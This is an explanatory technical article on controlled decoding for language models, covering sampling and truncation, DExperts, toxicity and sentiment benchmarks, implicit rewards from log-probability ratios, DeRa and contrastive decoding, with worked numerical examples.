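# Controlled decoding: steering a language model's text by changing its output probabilities

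## How a language model chooses each token, and where control can enter

Controlled decoding is a family of techniques for steering what a language model writes without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. A language model is a neural network that takes in some text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. Decoding is the procedure that uses those probabilities to produce text. To give the text a particular property, such as a positive tone or an absence of insults, controlled decoding alters the probabilities after the model has computed them, or draws whole texts from an altered distribution. Other ways to get such a property are to train the model further or to ask for it in the prompt.

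The best-known methods date from the years just after GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. Models of that generation could produce abusive text from harmless prompts, and the largest soon became too expensive for most researchers to retrain. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) cited that expense as a reason to steer large models with small ones.

### From logits to a token

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A modern vocabulary often holds more than 100,000 of them, as Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. At each step the model takes the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function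 turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Suppose only three tokens can follow the prefix "She read the letter and". The base model, the one being steered, gives "thanked" a logit of 2.0, "insulted" 1.5 and "ignored" 0.5. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65, and dividing each by their sum, 13.52, gives probabilities of about 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122. The decoder samples one token with these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step.

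The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding 1 to the logit of "thanked" alone multiplies its odds against each other token by e, about 2.72, which raises its probability from 0.547 to 0.766. Adding to a logit is therefore equivalent to multiplying that token's probability and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one, and much of the mathematics of controlled decoding relies on this equivalence.

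### Temperature and truncation

One reason to draw tokens at random is that searching for the most probable text can produce repetition. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tried both methods on GPT-2 Large. Beam search, which carries several high-probability partial texts forward and keeps the best, got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. Drawing straight from the model's probabilities gave incoherent text. They traced the incoherence to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are drawn too often. If the tail holds just 1% of the probability at every step, a 200-token text has only a 13% chance of avoiding it.

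One remedy is temperature, a number t by which the decoder divides every logit before applying softmax. A t below 1 widens the gaps between logits and favours the most likely tokens, while a t above 1 narrows the gaps and flattens the distribution, but neither removes any token altogether.

Truncation does. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales. In the example, k = 2 drops "ignored".

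| Token | Logit | Probability at t = 1 | At t = 0.5 | At t = 2 | Top-k with k = 2, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thanked | 2.0 | 0.547 | 0.705 | 0.444 | 0.622 |
| insulted | 1.5 | 0.331 | 0.259 | 0.346 | 0.378 |
| ignored | 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.035 | 0.210 | 0 |

No single k in top-k sampling suits every prefix. A small k makes the text bland when hundreds of tokens are reasonable, and a large k lets in nonsense when only one or two are. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens (the nucleus) whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, p = 0.8 keeps "thanked" and "insulted", because "thanked" alone has a probability of 0.547 and the two together reach 0.878. Raising p to 0.9 keeps all three tokens. On GPT-2, the nucleus tended to range from one token to about a thousand, depending on the prefix.

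Discarding low-probability tokens began as a heuristic, but it now has some theoretical support. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has nonzero probability in the true distribution of language, which the model is trained to approximate.

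How much truncation helps depends on the model and the temperature. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open-weight models on school mathematics problems and a multiple-choice exam. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 accuracy points on the exam because their output ran to the length limit or never stated an answer. Truncation recovered most of the loss. For the models that kept their accuracy, truncation did no better than plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, which are both within the typical default range of 0.6 to 1.0. Newer truncation rules may also add little to older ones. *Min-p* sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's, and *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) reports that it has no advantage on benchmarks when every sampler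 gets the same amount of tuning.

In controlled decoding, the order of truncation and steering matters more than the choice of truncation rule. Liu and colleagues truncate the base model's distribution first and then steer. Truncation sets a discarded token's logit to minus infinity, so no finite adjustment can restore it. Steering can then only reweight tokens that were already plausible under the base model, even if a token outside its nucleus would serve the desired attribute well.

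### The distribution that control aims at

An attribute is a property wanted in the finished text. The natural goal is to sample from p(text given attribute), the base model's own distribution restricted to texts that have the attribute. Bayes' rule spells it out:

p(text given attribute) = p(text) × p(attribute given text) / p(attribute)

If every finished text either has the attribute or lacks it, the middle term is 1 or 0. The formula then removes the texts that lack the attribute and leaves the rest in their original proportions. A program that always printed "What a wonderful letter!" would satisfy a demand for positive sentiment, but it would be a terrible sampler because it would discard nearly everything the base model learned about how positive texts vary.

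A simple method called rejection sampling samples from this target distribution exactly. It generates a text, checks it for the attribute, and, if the check fails, discards the text and tries again. Accepted texts appear in the right proportions because the check accepts every text with the attribute. If a single try succeeds with probability Z, the average number of tries is 1/Z. An attribute that appears in 1% of the base model's texts therefore takes 100 tries on average, and someone who stops after 100 will have no accepted text 37% of the time.

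Lipkin and colleagues relate the number of tries to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence of the target from the base distribution equals −log Z, so the number of tries grows exponentially with the divergence. Their analysis covers the choice of a single next token, but the identity also holds for whole texts. For the 1% attribute, the divergence is about 4.6, so it takes about exp(4.6) ≈ 100 tries.

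These odds are realistic. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) puts the acceptance rate below 1% in many structured domains, such as writing valid test files for a database engine. The paper's own sampler records every opening it finds to be invalid and never tries it again. In some of the paper's software tests, this brought the rejection rate down to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples, while a simpler adaptive method still rejected over 99% after 1,000. But the sampler needs a way to tell from an opening that no continuation will be valid. A grammar provides one, but sentiment does not, because a text that begins "She read the letter and insulted" may still end in a reconciliation.

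A decoder can forbid bad tokens at each step. For a single token, this gives exactly the same probabilities as rejection sampling. Banning "insulted", for example, leaves "thanked" at 0.818 and "ignored" at 0.182. Over a whole text, the two methods give different probabilities. Lipkin and colleagues use the example of a rule that no word may exceed five characters. Each token of "a 30-yr fixed mortg" passes the check, but the text then has no sensible continuation. Exact sampling would have avoided this earlier, because it accounts for the chance that each prefix will lead to a good ending.

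We want to know that chance, but in general we can't compute it, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prefix has 10^100 possible continuations of twenty tokens. Controlled decoding methods either approximate the chance or work without it.

### Where to intervene

Changing output probabilities is one of several places to exert control. Training-stage methods change the model's weights, by further training on chosen text or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores from a reward signal. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separates these from methods that act during generation. Among the methods that act during generation, *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompting, decoding and manipulating internal activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes between prefix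 and logits. For instance, someone can add a fixed "steering vector" to those activations and let the rest of the network run as usual.

The categories overlap a little. PPLM, an early method, uses gradients from a classifier to adjust the model's activations at each step, but researchers often count it as a decoding method because it doesn't change the weights. It was also slow. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

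Steering a model through its output probabilities requires access to those probabilities, but not to the model's internals. When Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, they could see only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, so they reweighted those. Some commercial models now offer outside users even less access. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature, top-p and top-k as settings that the model ignores, and OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference states that support for parameters varies between models, especially newer reasoning models. Anyone who wants full control over decoding is best served by a model they can run themselves.

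Most of what follows covers three families of methods. DExperts uses two auxiliary language models, an expert trained on text with the desired property and an anti-expert trained on text with the undesired one. It subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's and adds the difference to the base model's logits. FUDGE and GeDi reweight each candidate token by an estimate of how likely the text is to have the desired attribute if that token comes next. COLD and MuCoLa score a whole text with an energy function, which is lower for better texts, and search for low-energy texts by Langevin dynamics instead of choosing tokens strictly from left to right. Langevin dynamics repeatedly steps down the gradient of the energy and adds random noise.

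### The standard toxicity test

For years, researchers have usually compared these different methods on a test called RealToxicityPrompts. To build it, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from a large collection of English web pages, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt for a model to continue. Perspective API, a free service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores each text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the test counts a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. The service defines a toxic comment as one so rude or unreasonable that it would probably drive others out of the conversation.

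Liu and colleagues used the version that matters most for later comparisons. They drew 10,000 non-toxic prompts at random, so that any toxicity would come from the model, and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. They summarised the results with two measures. Average maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

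Both numbers measure bad cases rather than typical ones. Unsteered GPT-2 Large had an average maximum toxicity of 0.527 and a toxicity probability of 0.520. A toxicity probability that high can occur even when far fewer than half of the continuations are toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk and the draws were independent, a rate of about 3% per continuation would be enough, since 25 continuations would then have roughly even odds of including at least one toxic one. Real prompts differ in risk, so the true average rate would be somewhat higher.

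A model could get a perfect toxicity score by producing gibberish or repeating one polite sentence, so the test also measures perplexity and diversity. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, here the larger GPT-2 XL. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. Unsteered GPT-2 Large scored 25.45, roughly equivalent to choosing among 25 equally likely tokens at every step. Researchers read lower values as more fluent, though Holtzman and colleagues showed that very low values can signal repetition. Diversity is the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) among a prompt's continuations, divided by the length of the text. Liu and colleagues' baseline scored 0.58 for single tokens and 0.85 for both pairs and triples.

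*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the test to evaluate GPT-2 and DExperts. But Perspective, which scores the test's outputs, will run only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw has also retrained Perspective without notice over the years, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes scores from different dates incomparable.

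The first results on the test showed that crude control does little. When Gehman and colleagues banned a list of swearwords and slurs from the output of a small GPT-2, the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.43. They also learned a fixed toxicity score for each token and used it to shift the logits, which gave 0.39. Further training on non-toxic text gave 0.23. A fixed score per token can't account for the preceding text, on which toxicity heavily depends. The word "her" is harmless in most sentences, but much less so after "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", an example from Liu and colleagues.

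## Adding a desired model's logits and subtracting an undesired model's

DExperts replaces the fixed score per token with the difference between the expert's logit and the anti-expert's, which depends on the preceding words. In the "he grabbed" sentence, the anti-expert gives "her" a higher logit than "his". In a sample from Liu and colleagues, the steered GPT-2 writes that the man grabs the car keys off a hook and flees.

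### Three models, one prefix

Liu and colleagues made the expert and anti-expert by fine-tuning copies of GPT-2, which means training them a little further, on online comments that human annotators had labelled for toxicity. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator called toxic. The base model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and the experts and anti-experts came in three sizes, from 124 million parameters up to the size of the base model. On one GPU, the smallest anti-expert took 18 minutes to train and the largest expert more than 14 hours.

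To choose a token, the decoder feeds the same prefix to all three models. The base model returns logits z, the expert z⁺ and the anti-expert z⁻. The decoder combines them:

p(token) = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

It samples a token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs all three models again. The number α is the control strength, and setting it to 0 leaves the base model's distribution unchanged. The three models must share a vocabulary, because the formula adds and subtracts their logits token by token.

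Suppose that after "She read the letter and" the expert gives "thanked", "insulted" and "ignored" logits of 2, 0 and 1, and the anti-expert gives them 1, 2 and 1.

| Token | Base logit | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert − anti-expert | Probability at α = 0 | At α = 1 | At α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thanked | 2.0 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0.547 | 0.899 | 0.969 |
| insulted | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.331 | 0.027 | 0.0015 |
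| ignored | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.122 | 0.074 | 0.029 |

At α = 1 the combined logits are 3.0, −0.5 and 0.5. The logit of "ignored" is unchanged because the two auxiliary models give it the same logit, but its probability falls because "thanked" takes a larger share of the total. A negative α steers the other way. At α = −1, the probability of "insulted" rises to 0.88. Liu and colleagues used negative values to produce negative sentiment, and they warned that people could use the same technique to generate hateful text on purpose.

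The formula has an equivalent form in probabilities. Softmax exponentiates the combined logit, and

exp(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)) = exp(z) × (exp(z⁺) / exp(z⁻))^α

For each model, the exponential of a token's logit equals the token's probability multiplied by that model's sum of exponentials. The sum is the same for every token, so it drops out when the decoder rescales the results to add up to one. What remains is

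p(token) ∝ p_base × (p_expert / p_anti-expert)^α

where ∝ means "proportional to". In the example, the expert gives "thanked" a probability of 0.665 and the anti-expert gives it 0.212, a ratio of 3.14. For "insulted" the ratio is 0.090 / 0.576, or 0.156, and for "ignored" it is 1.15. Multiplying the base probabilities by these ratios gives 1.716, 0.052 and 0.141, and dividing by their sum gives 0.899, 0.027 and 0.074, as before.

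Liu and colleagues describe this as a product of experts, a distribution made by multiplying several models' probabilities and rescaling. The method divides by the anti-expert's probabilities. A token is generally likely only if the base model and the expert both assign it a fairly high probability and the anti-expert assigns it a lower one.

### Why truncation comes first

Dividing by a probability is risky when the probability is close to zero, so DExperts cuts the base model's distribution down to its nucleus before adding or subtracting the other models' logits.

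*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) scores each token by its log-probability under a large model minus its log-probability under a small one. Used alone, this score can favor a token that is very unlikely under both models. In a passage that should have continued with "1961", the large model gave "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. "NetMessage" got the highest score of any token because the first probability is about 37,500 times the second.

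DExperts also multiplies by the base model's probability, which offers some protection, but not enough. If the letter example had a fourth token with a base probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and those same two probabilities under the expert and the anti-expert, the squared ratio at α = 2 would be about 1.4 billion. The token's weight before rescaling would be 4.2, against 5.4 for "thanked", so the decoder would pick this nonsense token about 43% of the time. Truncation removes the token before the ratio is applied.

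Later methods keep some version of this filter. Li and colleagues discard every token whose probability under the large model is less than a tenth of the top token's. *PromptCD* (2026), which contrasts a positive and a negative prompt, applies the same kind of threshold to the probabilities under the positive prompt.

The filter can also disable steering. When the base model gives one token a probability above 90%, a nucleus with p = 0.9 contains only that token, so the auxiliary models have no influence. This is usually harmless. For example, both of Li and colleagues' models gave "orn" a probability close to 0.99 after "unic", and there is no reason to steer away from "unicorn". But if the near-certain token is a slur, DExperts will output it because no other token passes the filter.

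### What each auxiliary model contributes

Liu and colleagues tested the two auxiliary models separately and together on the 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, using α = 2 whenever they steered the base model. In the table below, "expert alone" means text generated directly from the fine-tuned non-toxic model. For "anti-expert alone", they replaced the expert with the base model, so the combined logits become (1 + α)z − αz⁻.

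| Setup | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| Expert alone (large) | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| Anti-expert alone (large) | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| Both, small | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 |
| Both, large | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

Training on clean text alone did little to reduce toxicity. A model fine-tuned on 1.4 million harmless comments still produced at least one toxic continuation for 46% of the prompts. Most of the reduction came from the anti-expert, which by itself brought the figure down to 19%, lower than any earlier method in the same test.

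Using the anti-expert alone did more damage to the text, however, doubling perplexity and making the continuations more repetitive. This is probably because the anti-expert's output is more abusive than the base model's and closer in style to online comments, and subtracting its logits penalises both traits. The expert was trained on comments from the same source, so when the decoder subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, much of the comment style cancels and the difference in toxicity remains. Liu and colleagues chose the expert's training data for this reason, and did not expect the expert to be free of bias.

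The auxiliary models don't need to be as large as the base. The two small models, each about a sixth the size of GPT-2 Large, reduced toxicity slightly more than the large pair did, but the text had somewhat higher perplexity.

The auxiliary models also need little data. When Liu and colleagues trained each one on only 40,960 tokens (about 650 toxic comments for the anti-expert), average maximum toxicity fell to roughly the level of GeDi, the strongest earlier method they tested. Training took about three minutes on one GPU, though larger datasets gave better results. Because an anti-expert needs so little data and training, one could be tailored to a single community's idea of what is offensive. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) pursues that aim without training any auxiliary models. It applies the DExperts formula to three parallel runs, one plain, one with a context for the desired style and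 one with a context for the toxic style, and picks the two contexts according to the kind of toxicity that most bothers the user.

Liu and colleagues also steered GPT-3 Ada, adjusting only the 100 tokens whose probabilities they could see at each step. Toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111, and average maximum toxicity fell from 0.525 to 0.293. The experts were still fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, which uses the same vocabulary as GPT-3, so the auxiliary models don't have to be derived from the model they steer. Liu and colleagues gave no fluency scores for this test.

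Results on other models have been mixed. *UniDetox* (2025) found that DExperts did poorly on OPT-6.7B but better on Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* tested DExperts on GPT-2 Small, reusing the original auxiliary models and drawing one continuation per prompt. The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to zero, but generation took ten times as long as with plain GPT-2. Liu and colleagues had measured a slowdown of 2 to 3.5 times.

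The replication then tested DExperts on ToxiGen, a dataset of prejudiced statements worded politely and without slurs, and 1.5% of the steered outputs scored as toxic. The replication attributes these to the anti-expert's training data, which was mostly overt abuse. That is plausible, but the replication did not run unsteered GPT-2 on the same prompts, so we can't tell how much DExperts helped. The true share of toxic outputs may also be higher, because Perspective, which scored them, is weak at detecting implicit hate.

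Retraining Perspective can change which model looks best. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023) rescored the outputs of every model in the HELM benchmark with a newer version of Perspective and got a different ranking.

### Steering sentiment, and why avoidance is not enough

Toxicity is something to avoid, whereas a user may want either positive or negative sentiment. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-2 model, the expert, on about 5,000 positive movie reviews and another, the anti-expert, on slightly fewer negative ones. Each model took less than four minutes to train.

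The prompts were the openings of sentences from web pages, sorted by how unsteered GPT-2 Large continued them. Neutral prompts had 12 or 13 positive continuations out of 25, and negative prompts had none. The test was to produce positive continuations from both kinds, with α = 3.2 for the expert and anti-expert together and 2.0 for the anti-expert alone.

| Setup | Positive continuations, neutral prompts | Positive continuations, negative prompts | Perplexity |
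|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50% | 0% | 29.28 |
| Positive expert alone | 80% | 44% | 64.32 |
| Negative anti-expert alone | 61% | 4% | 46.00 |
| Both, large | 94% | 36% | 45.83 |

The expert alone did best on negative prompts, but often by changing the subject. Given "Trust in automation can only evolve from", it continued with "the emotions and ideas in the heart of the story", which reads like a film review. Using both models, Liu and colleagues got a continuation about experience, research and business relationships. Both auxiliary models produce text that resembles film reviews, so subtracting one model's logits from the other's largely cancels the film vocabulary and leaves the difference in sentiment.

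After negative prompts, the anti-expert alone made only 4% of continuations positive, against 36% for the pair. Its lower α may account for some of the gap, but the letter example suggests a more basic cause, which is that most text that isn't negative isn't positive either. The anti-expert gives "thanked" and "ignored" the same logit, so subtracting its logits makes "insulted" less likely without making "thanked" any more likely relative to "ignored". Only the expert, which gives them logits of 2 and 1, favors "thanked" over "ignored".

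Using the base model as the expert gives even worse results on these prompts. The factor (1 + α) in front of z amplifies whatever the base model already makes likely, and a negative prompt makes negative continuations likely. The problem is milder with toxicity because the goal is only to avoid toxic text. Once abusive tokens are unlikely, almost anything else the base model would write is acceptable.

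Steering in the negative direction was easier. With both large models and α = −3.2, about 64% of the continuations after positive prompts were negative. Liu and colleagues suspect that turning a positive opening negative is easier than the reverse.

These figures are less reliable because the classifier that counted positive continuations was trained on the same movie-review dataset as the expert and anti-expert. It may have counted some continuations as positive because of words that a human reader would not find especially positive.

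### Human ratings

To check the automatic scores, Liu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of continuations, with three workers judging each pair. In the sentiment test of 1,200 pairs, the workers confirmed that DExperts was better at reaching the desired sentiment. When the task was to turn a positive prompt negative, they preferred DExperts in 62% to 78% of comparisons with plain GPT-2 and three of the four other methods.

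The toxicity result was more modest. Across 960 pairs, which also covered other methods, workers judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. This small difference is consistent with the large drop in toxicity probability because that measure depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while the workers saw continuations drawn at random.

The workers also rated DExperts and GPT-2 as equally fluent, but Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024) did not reproduce this result in *ReproHum #0927-03*. They put the same question to 96 new participants, who chose "equally fluent" less often than the original workers had. The share preferring DExperts to GPT-2 rose from 30% to 39%. This increase is weak evidence for DExperts because the participants barely agreed with one another. Their agreement score averaged 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

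Dinkar and colleagues then collected 20 ratings per pair instead of three on a subset of the data. In one comparison, DExperts went from less fluent to more fluent than a GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic web text. When seven participants repeated the task a month later, they were only moderately consistent with their earlier answers. Three ratings per pair were too few, and the human evidence doesn't show whether DExperts harms fluency.

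### Fluency as alpha grows

Perplexity shows the loss of fluency more clearly, though it is only a rough guide. It rose from 25 to 32 in the toxicity test, where α was 2, and from 29 to 46 in the sentiment test, where α was 3.2. Liu and colleagues varied α from −3.4 to 3.4 for sentiment and from 1.0 to 2.2 for toxicity, and found a smooth trade-off between fluency and control in both cases. They chose 3.2 for sentiment because beyond that point, further losses of fluency brought less and less additional control.

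Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Air-Decoding* that once control strength passes a critical value, fluency drops so fast that the text becomes unusable. They call this attribute collapse and trace it to words that carry the attribute strongly. In their example, after the prompt "The painting", a positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and a negative model gives it 0.01, while "of" gets 0.03 from the positive model and 0.05 from the negative one.

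With those numbers and α = 1, the DExperts formula would multiply the probability of "good" by 10 and that of "of" by 0.6, which raises the ratio of "good" to "of" by a factor of about 17. At α = 3.2, the factor is about 8,000. Even a base model that strongly favoured "The painting of" would then write "The painting good", as long as truncation had not removed "good".

To remedy this, Zhong and colleagues replace each auxiliary probability p with −1/ln p before taking ratios. This keeps the tokens in the same order but brings their values much closer together. The ratio for "good", for example, shrinks from 10 to 2. In their own sentiment test on GPT-2 Medium, DExperts reached the target sentiment in 94.7% of texts with a perplexity of 52, while their method reached it in 96.8% with a perplexity of 27. They also trained their auxiliary models differently, so the compression may not explain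 the whole gain.

A suitable α also depends on the base model. For GPT-2 Small, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* found that Liu and colleagues' value of 2.0 produced repetitive text, so it used 1.5 and added a penalty for repeated tokens.

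## What the difference between two models' logits measures

DExperts uses the difference between the expert's logits and the anti-expert's as a practical signal that a token suits the desired attribute. Research on training models from human preferences gives such differences a more exact meaning. When a model has been tuned, the log of the ratio of its probability for a text to the original model's is a kind of reward that measures how strongly the tuning favoured that text.

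### Recovering a reward from two models

Developers often tune language models by reinforcement learning. A reward function r scores each finished text, and training raises the average reward while penalising departure from the reference model, which is the model before tuning. If p is the distribution of the model in training, the goal is to maximise

average of r(text) under p − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

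where KL is the KL divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. For any one prompt, consider the distribution

p*(text) = p_ref(text) × exp(r(text)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all texts add up to one. Rewriting p_ref in terms of p* turns the goal into

β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible tuned model is p* itself. Taking logs of its formula gives

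log(p_tuned(text) / p_ref(text)) = r(text)/β − log Z

Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. The difference between their log ratios is then the difference between their rewards divided by β. Two models can therefore rank finished answers without a separate reward model.

Conversely, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) note in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that any tuned model is optimal for some reward, because we can define the reward as β times the log ratio. The interpretation therefore applies to every tuned model, but the recovered reward reflects whatever the tuning changed, which may not be what the developers wanted. In DExperts, both auxiliary models are tuned copies of GPT-2, so the log ratio between them is the expert's implicit reward minus the anti-expert's.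 That difference includes any habit that only one of them picked up from its training comments.

### What a single token's difference measures

A decoder chooses tokens, not whole texts. For a single token, as in DExperts, the logit difference amounts to a log ratio of probabilities, up to a constant that softmax removes. But a reward for a finished text arrives only at the end. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what the log ratio means before then:

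β log(p_tuned(token) / p_ref(token)) = r(token) + V(prefix + token) − V(prefix)

Here r(token) is any reward given at that step, which is zero until the last token if only finished texts are rewarded. V is a value function, which scores a prefix by the rewards its possible continuations would receive. The log ratio therefore measures how much a token improves or worsens the prospect of reward. V equals β times the log of the average of exp(future reward/β) over the reference model's continuations, so it gives high-reward continuations more weight than a plain average of future rewards would.

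Suppose β is 1, and a text that begins "She read the letter and" earns a reward of 1 if it ends happily and 0 otherwise. Before the next token, V is 0.725.

| Token | Reference probability | Continuations that end happily | V after the token | Log ratio | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thanked | 0.547 | 90% | 0.935 | +0.21 | 0.674 |
| insulted | 0.331 | 20% | 0.295 | −0.43 | 0.216 |
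| ignored | 0.122 | 50% | 0.620 | −0.10 | 0.110 |

"Ignored" has a negative log ratio even though half of its continuations end happily, because a happy ending was more likely before it. Over a whole text, the intermediate values of V cancel, so the log ratios add up to the final reward minus the starting value. This sum is about 0.28 for any text with a happy ending. If the text begins with "thanked", the first token contributes 0.21 of it. If the text begins with "insulted", the first token contributes −0.43, and the later tokens, in which the characters make up, contribute about 0.7.

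Trained models only approximate these values. *Se-DPO* (2026) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts and uses the log ratio as its reward. It found that the ranking of tokens by the size of their implicit reward moved closer to the final ranking during training, but the top fifth of tokens overlapped only partly with the final top fifth. A single token's difference is therefore a rough estimate, even when the total for a text is informative.

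### Steering a tuned model with its own earlier version

The derivation applies most directly when the model being steered is also the reference. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use this case to adjust how strongly a model is tuned without training it again. Their method, DeRa, computes

p(token) = softmax(z_ref + λ(z_tuned − z_ref))

This is the DExperts formula with the reference model as both base and anti-expert. It gives the reference model at λ = 0 and the tuned model at λ = 1, and values above 1 amplify the change that tuning made. For whole texts, multiplying p_ref by (p_tuned/p_ref)^λ and rescaling gives exactly the model that training with a penalty of β/λ would ideally have produced.

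Applying the same power token by token is only an approximation. In the letter example, ideal retraining with half the penalty would give "thanked" a probability of 0.744, but DeRa with λ = 2 gives it 0.777. The error arises because V depends on the penalty, so doubling the old differences doesn't give the new ones. DeRa gives too little weight to tokens such as "insulted", whose endings vary a lot.

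To see whether the error matters, Liu, Guo and colleagues trained T5-Large, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts with β = 0.1. They compared DeRa at values of λ from 0.5 to 10 with models retrained at the matching penalties. PaLM 2, a larger Google model, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa's win rates were close to those of the retrained models, even for λ above 1, and with both methods a weaker penalty than the original produced better summaries. But with Zephyr-7B, a chat model, DeRa's text at λ = 10 contained run-together words and stray capitals. DeRa also doubles decoding time and memory, so the researchers suggest using it to find a good penalty and then retraining once.

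A tuned model can still favour a worse text, because p* contains the reference model's probabilities as well as the reward. If the reference model makes one text ten times as likely as another whose reward is higher by 1, then at β = 1 the tuned model still makes the worse text 3.7 times as likely. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, respond by dropping the reference term and choosing

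next token = the plausible token with the largest log p_tuned − log p_ref

A token counts as plausible if the tuned model gives it at least a tenth of the top token's probability. Among those tokens, the rule matches DeRa as λ approaches infinity.

GPT-4 Turbo judged OLMo 2's responses to 805 prompts. OLMo 2 is a family of open models tuned with DPO. The judge preferred the rule to always taking the tuned model's most likely token in 71.5% of comparisons for the 7B model (7 billion parameters) and 75.2% for the 13B model. Human raters showed a weaker preference in a study of a 3B Llama model, choosing the rule over the tuned model's most likely tokens 58.7% of the time. The study had 502 judgments across several baselines.

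The advantage also depends on how the model was tuned. It shrank when Berdoz and colleagues trained all the weights of two Llama models, rather than only small add-on modules as in most of their experiments. In those tests, a baseline that kept the reference term, as DeRa does, earned a higher reward score than their rule in three of twelve combinations of model and dataset. Results were mixed for models tuned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, although the derivation should cover any model that reaches the optimum. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that PPO doesn't preserve the probability gap that their rule uses.

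### Subtracting a small model from a large one

Alignment-aware decoding takes its form, including the filter for plausible tokens, from contrastive decoding, which scores tokens by log p_large − log p_small. Li and colleagues subtract the small model because it shows undesired behaviours more strongly. For example, both models may give a repeated phrase the highest probability, but the large model often gives it less than the small model does, leaving more for good alternatives. A typical pair is GPT-2 XL and GPT-2 Small, according to *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022).

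When two models differ in size but not in tuning, the difference between their logits reflects what greater size adds, which isn't the same as what people prefer. Berdoz and colleagues compared this kind of difference with the kind that tuning produces, using an 8B Llama model tuned with DPO. They scored the responses with reward models trained on three preference datasets.

| Method | Argilla | Skywork | Nectar |
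|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model's most likely tokens | 2.55 | 13.64 | 2.12 |
| Contrastive decoding, subtracting a 1B model | 2.79 | 13.08 | 2.65 |
| Contrastive decoding, subtracting a 3B model | 2.46 | 10.88 | 2.51 |
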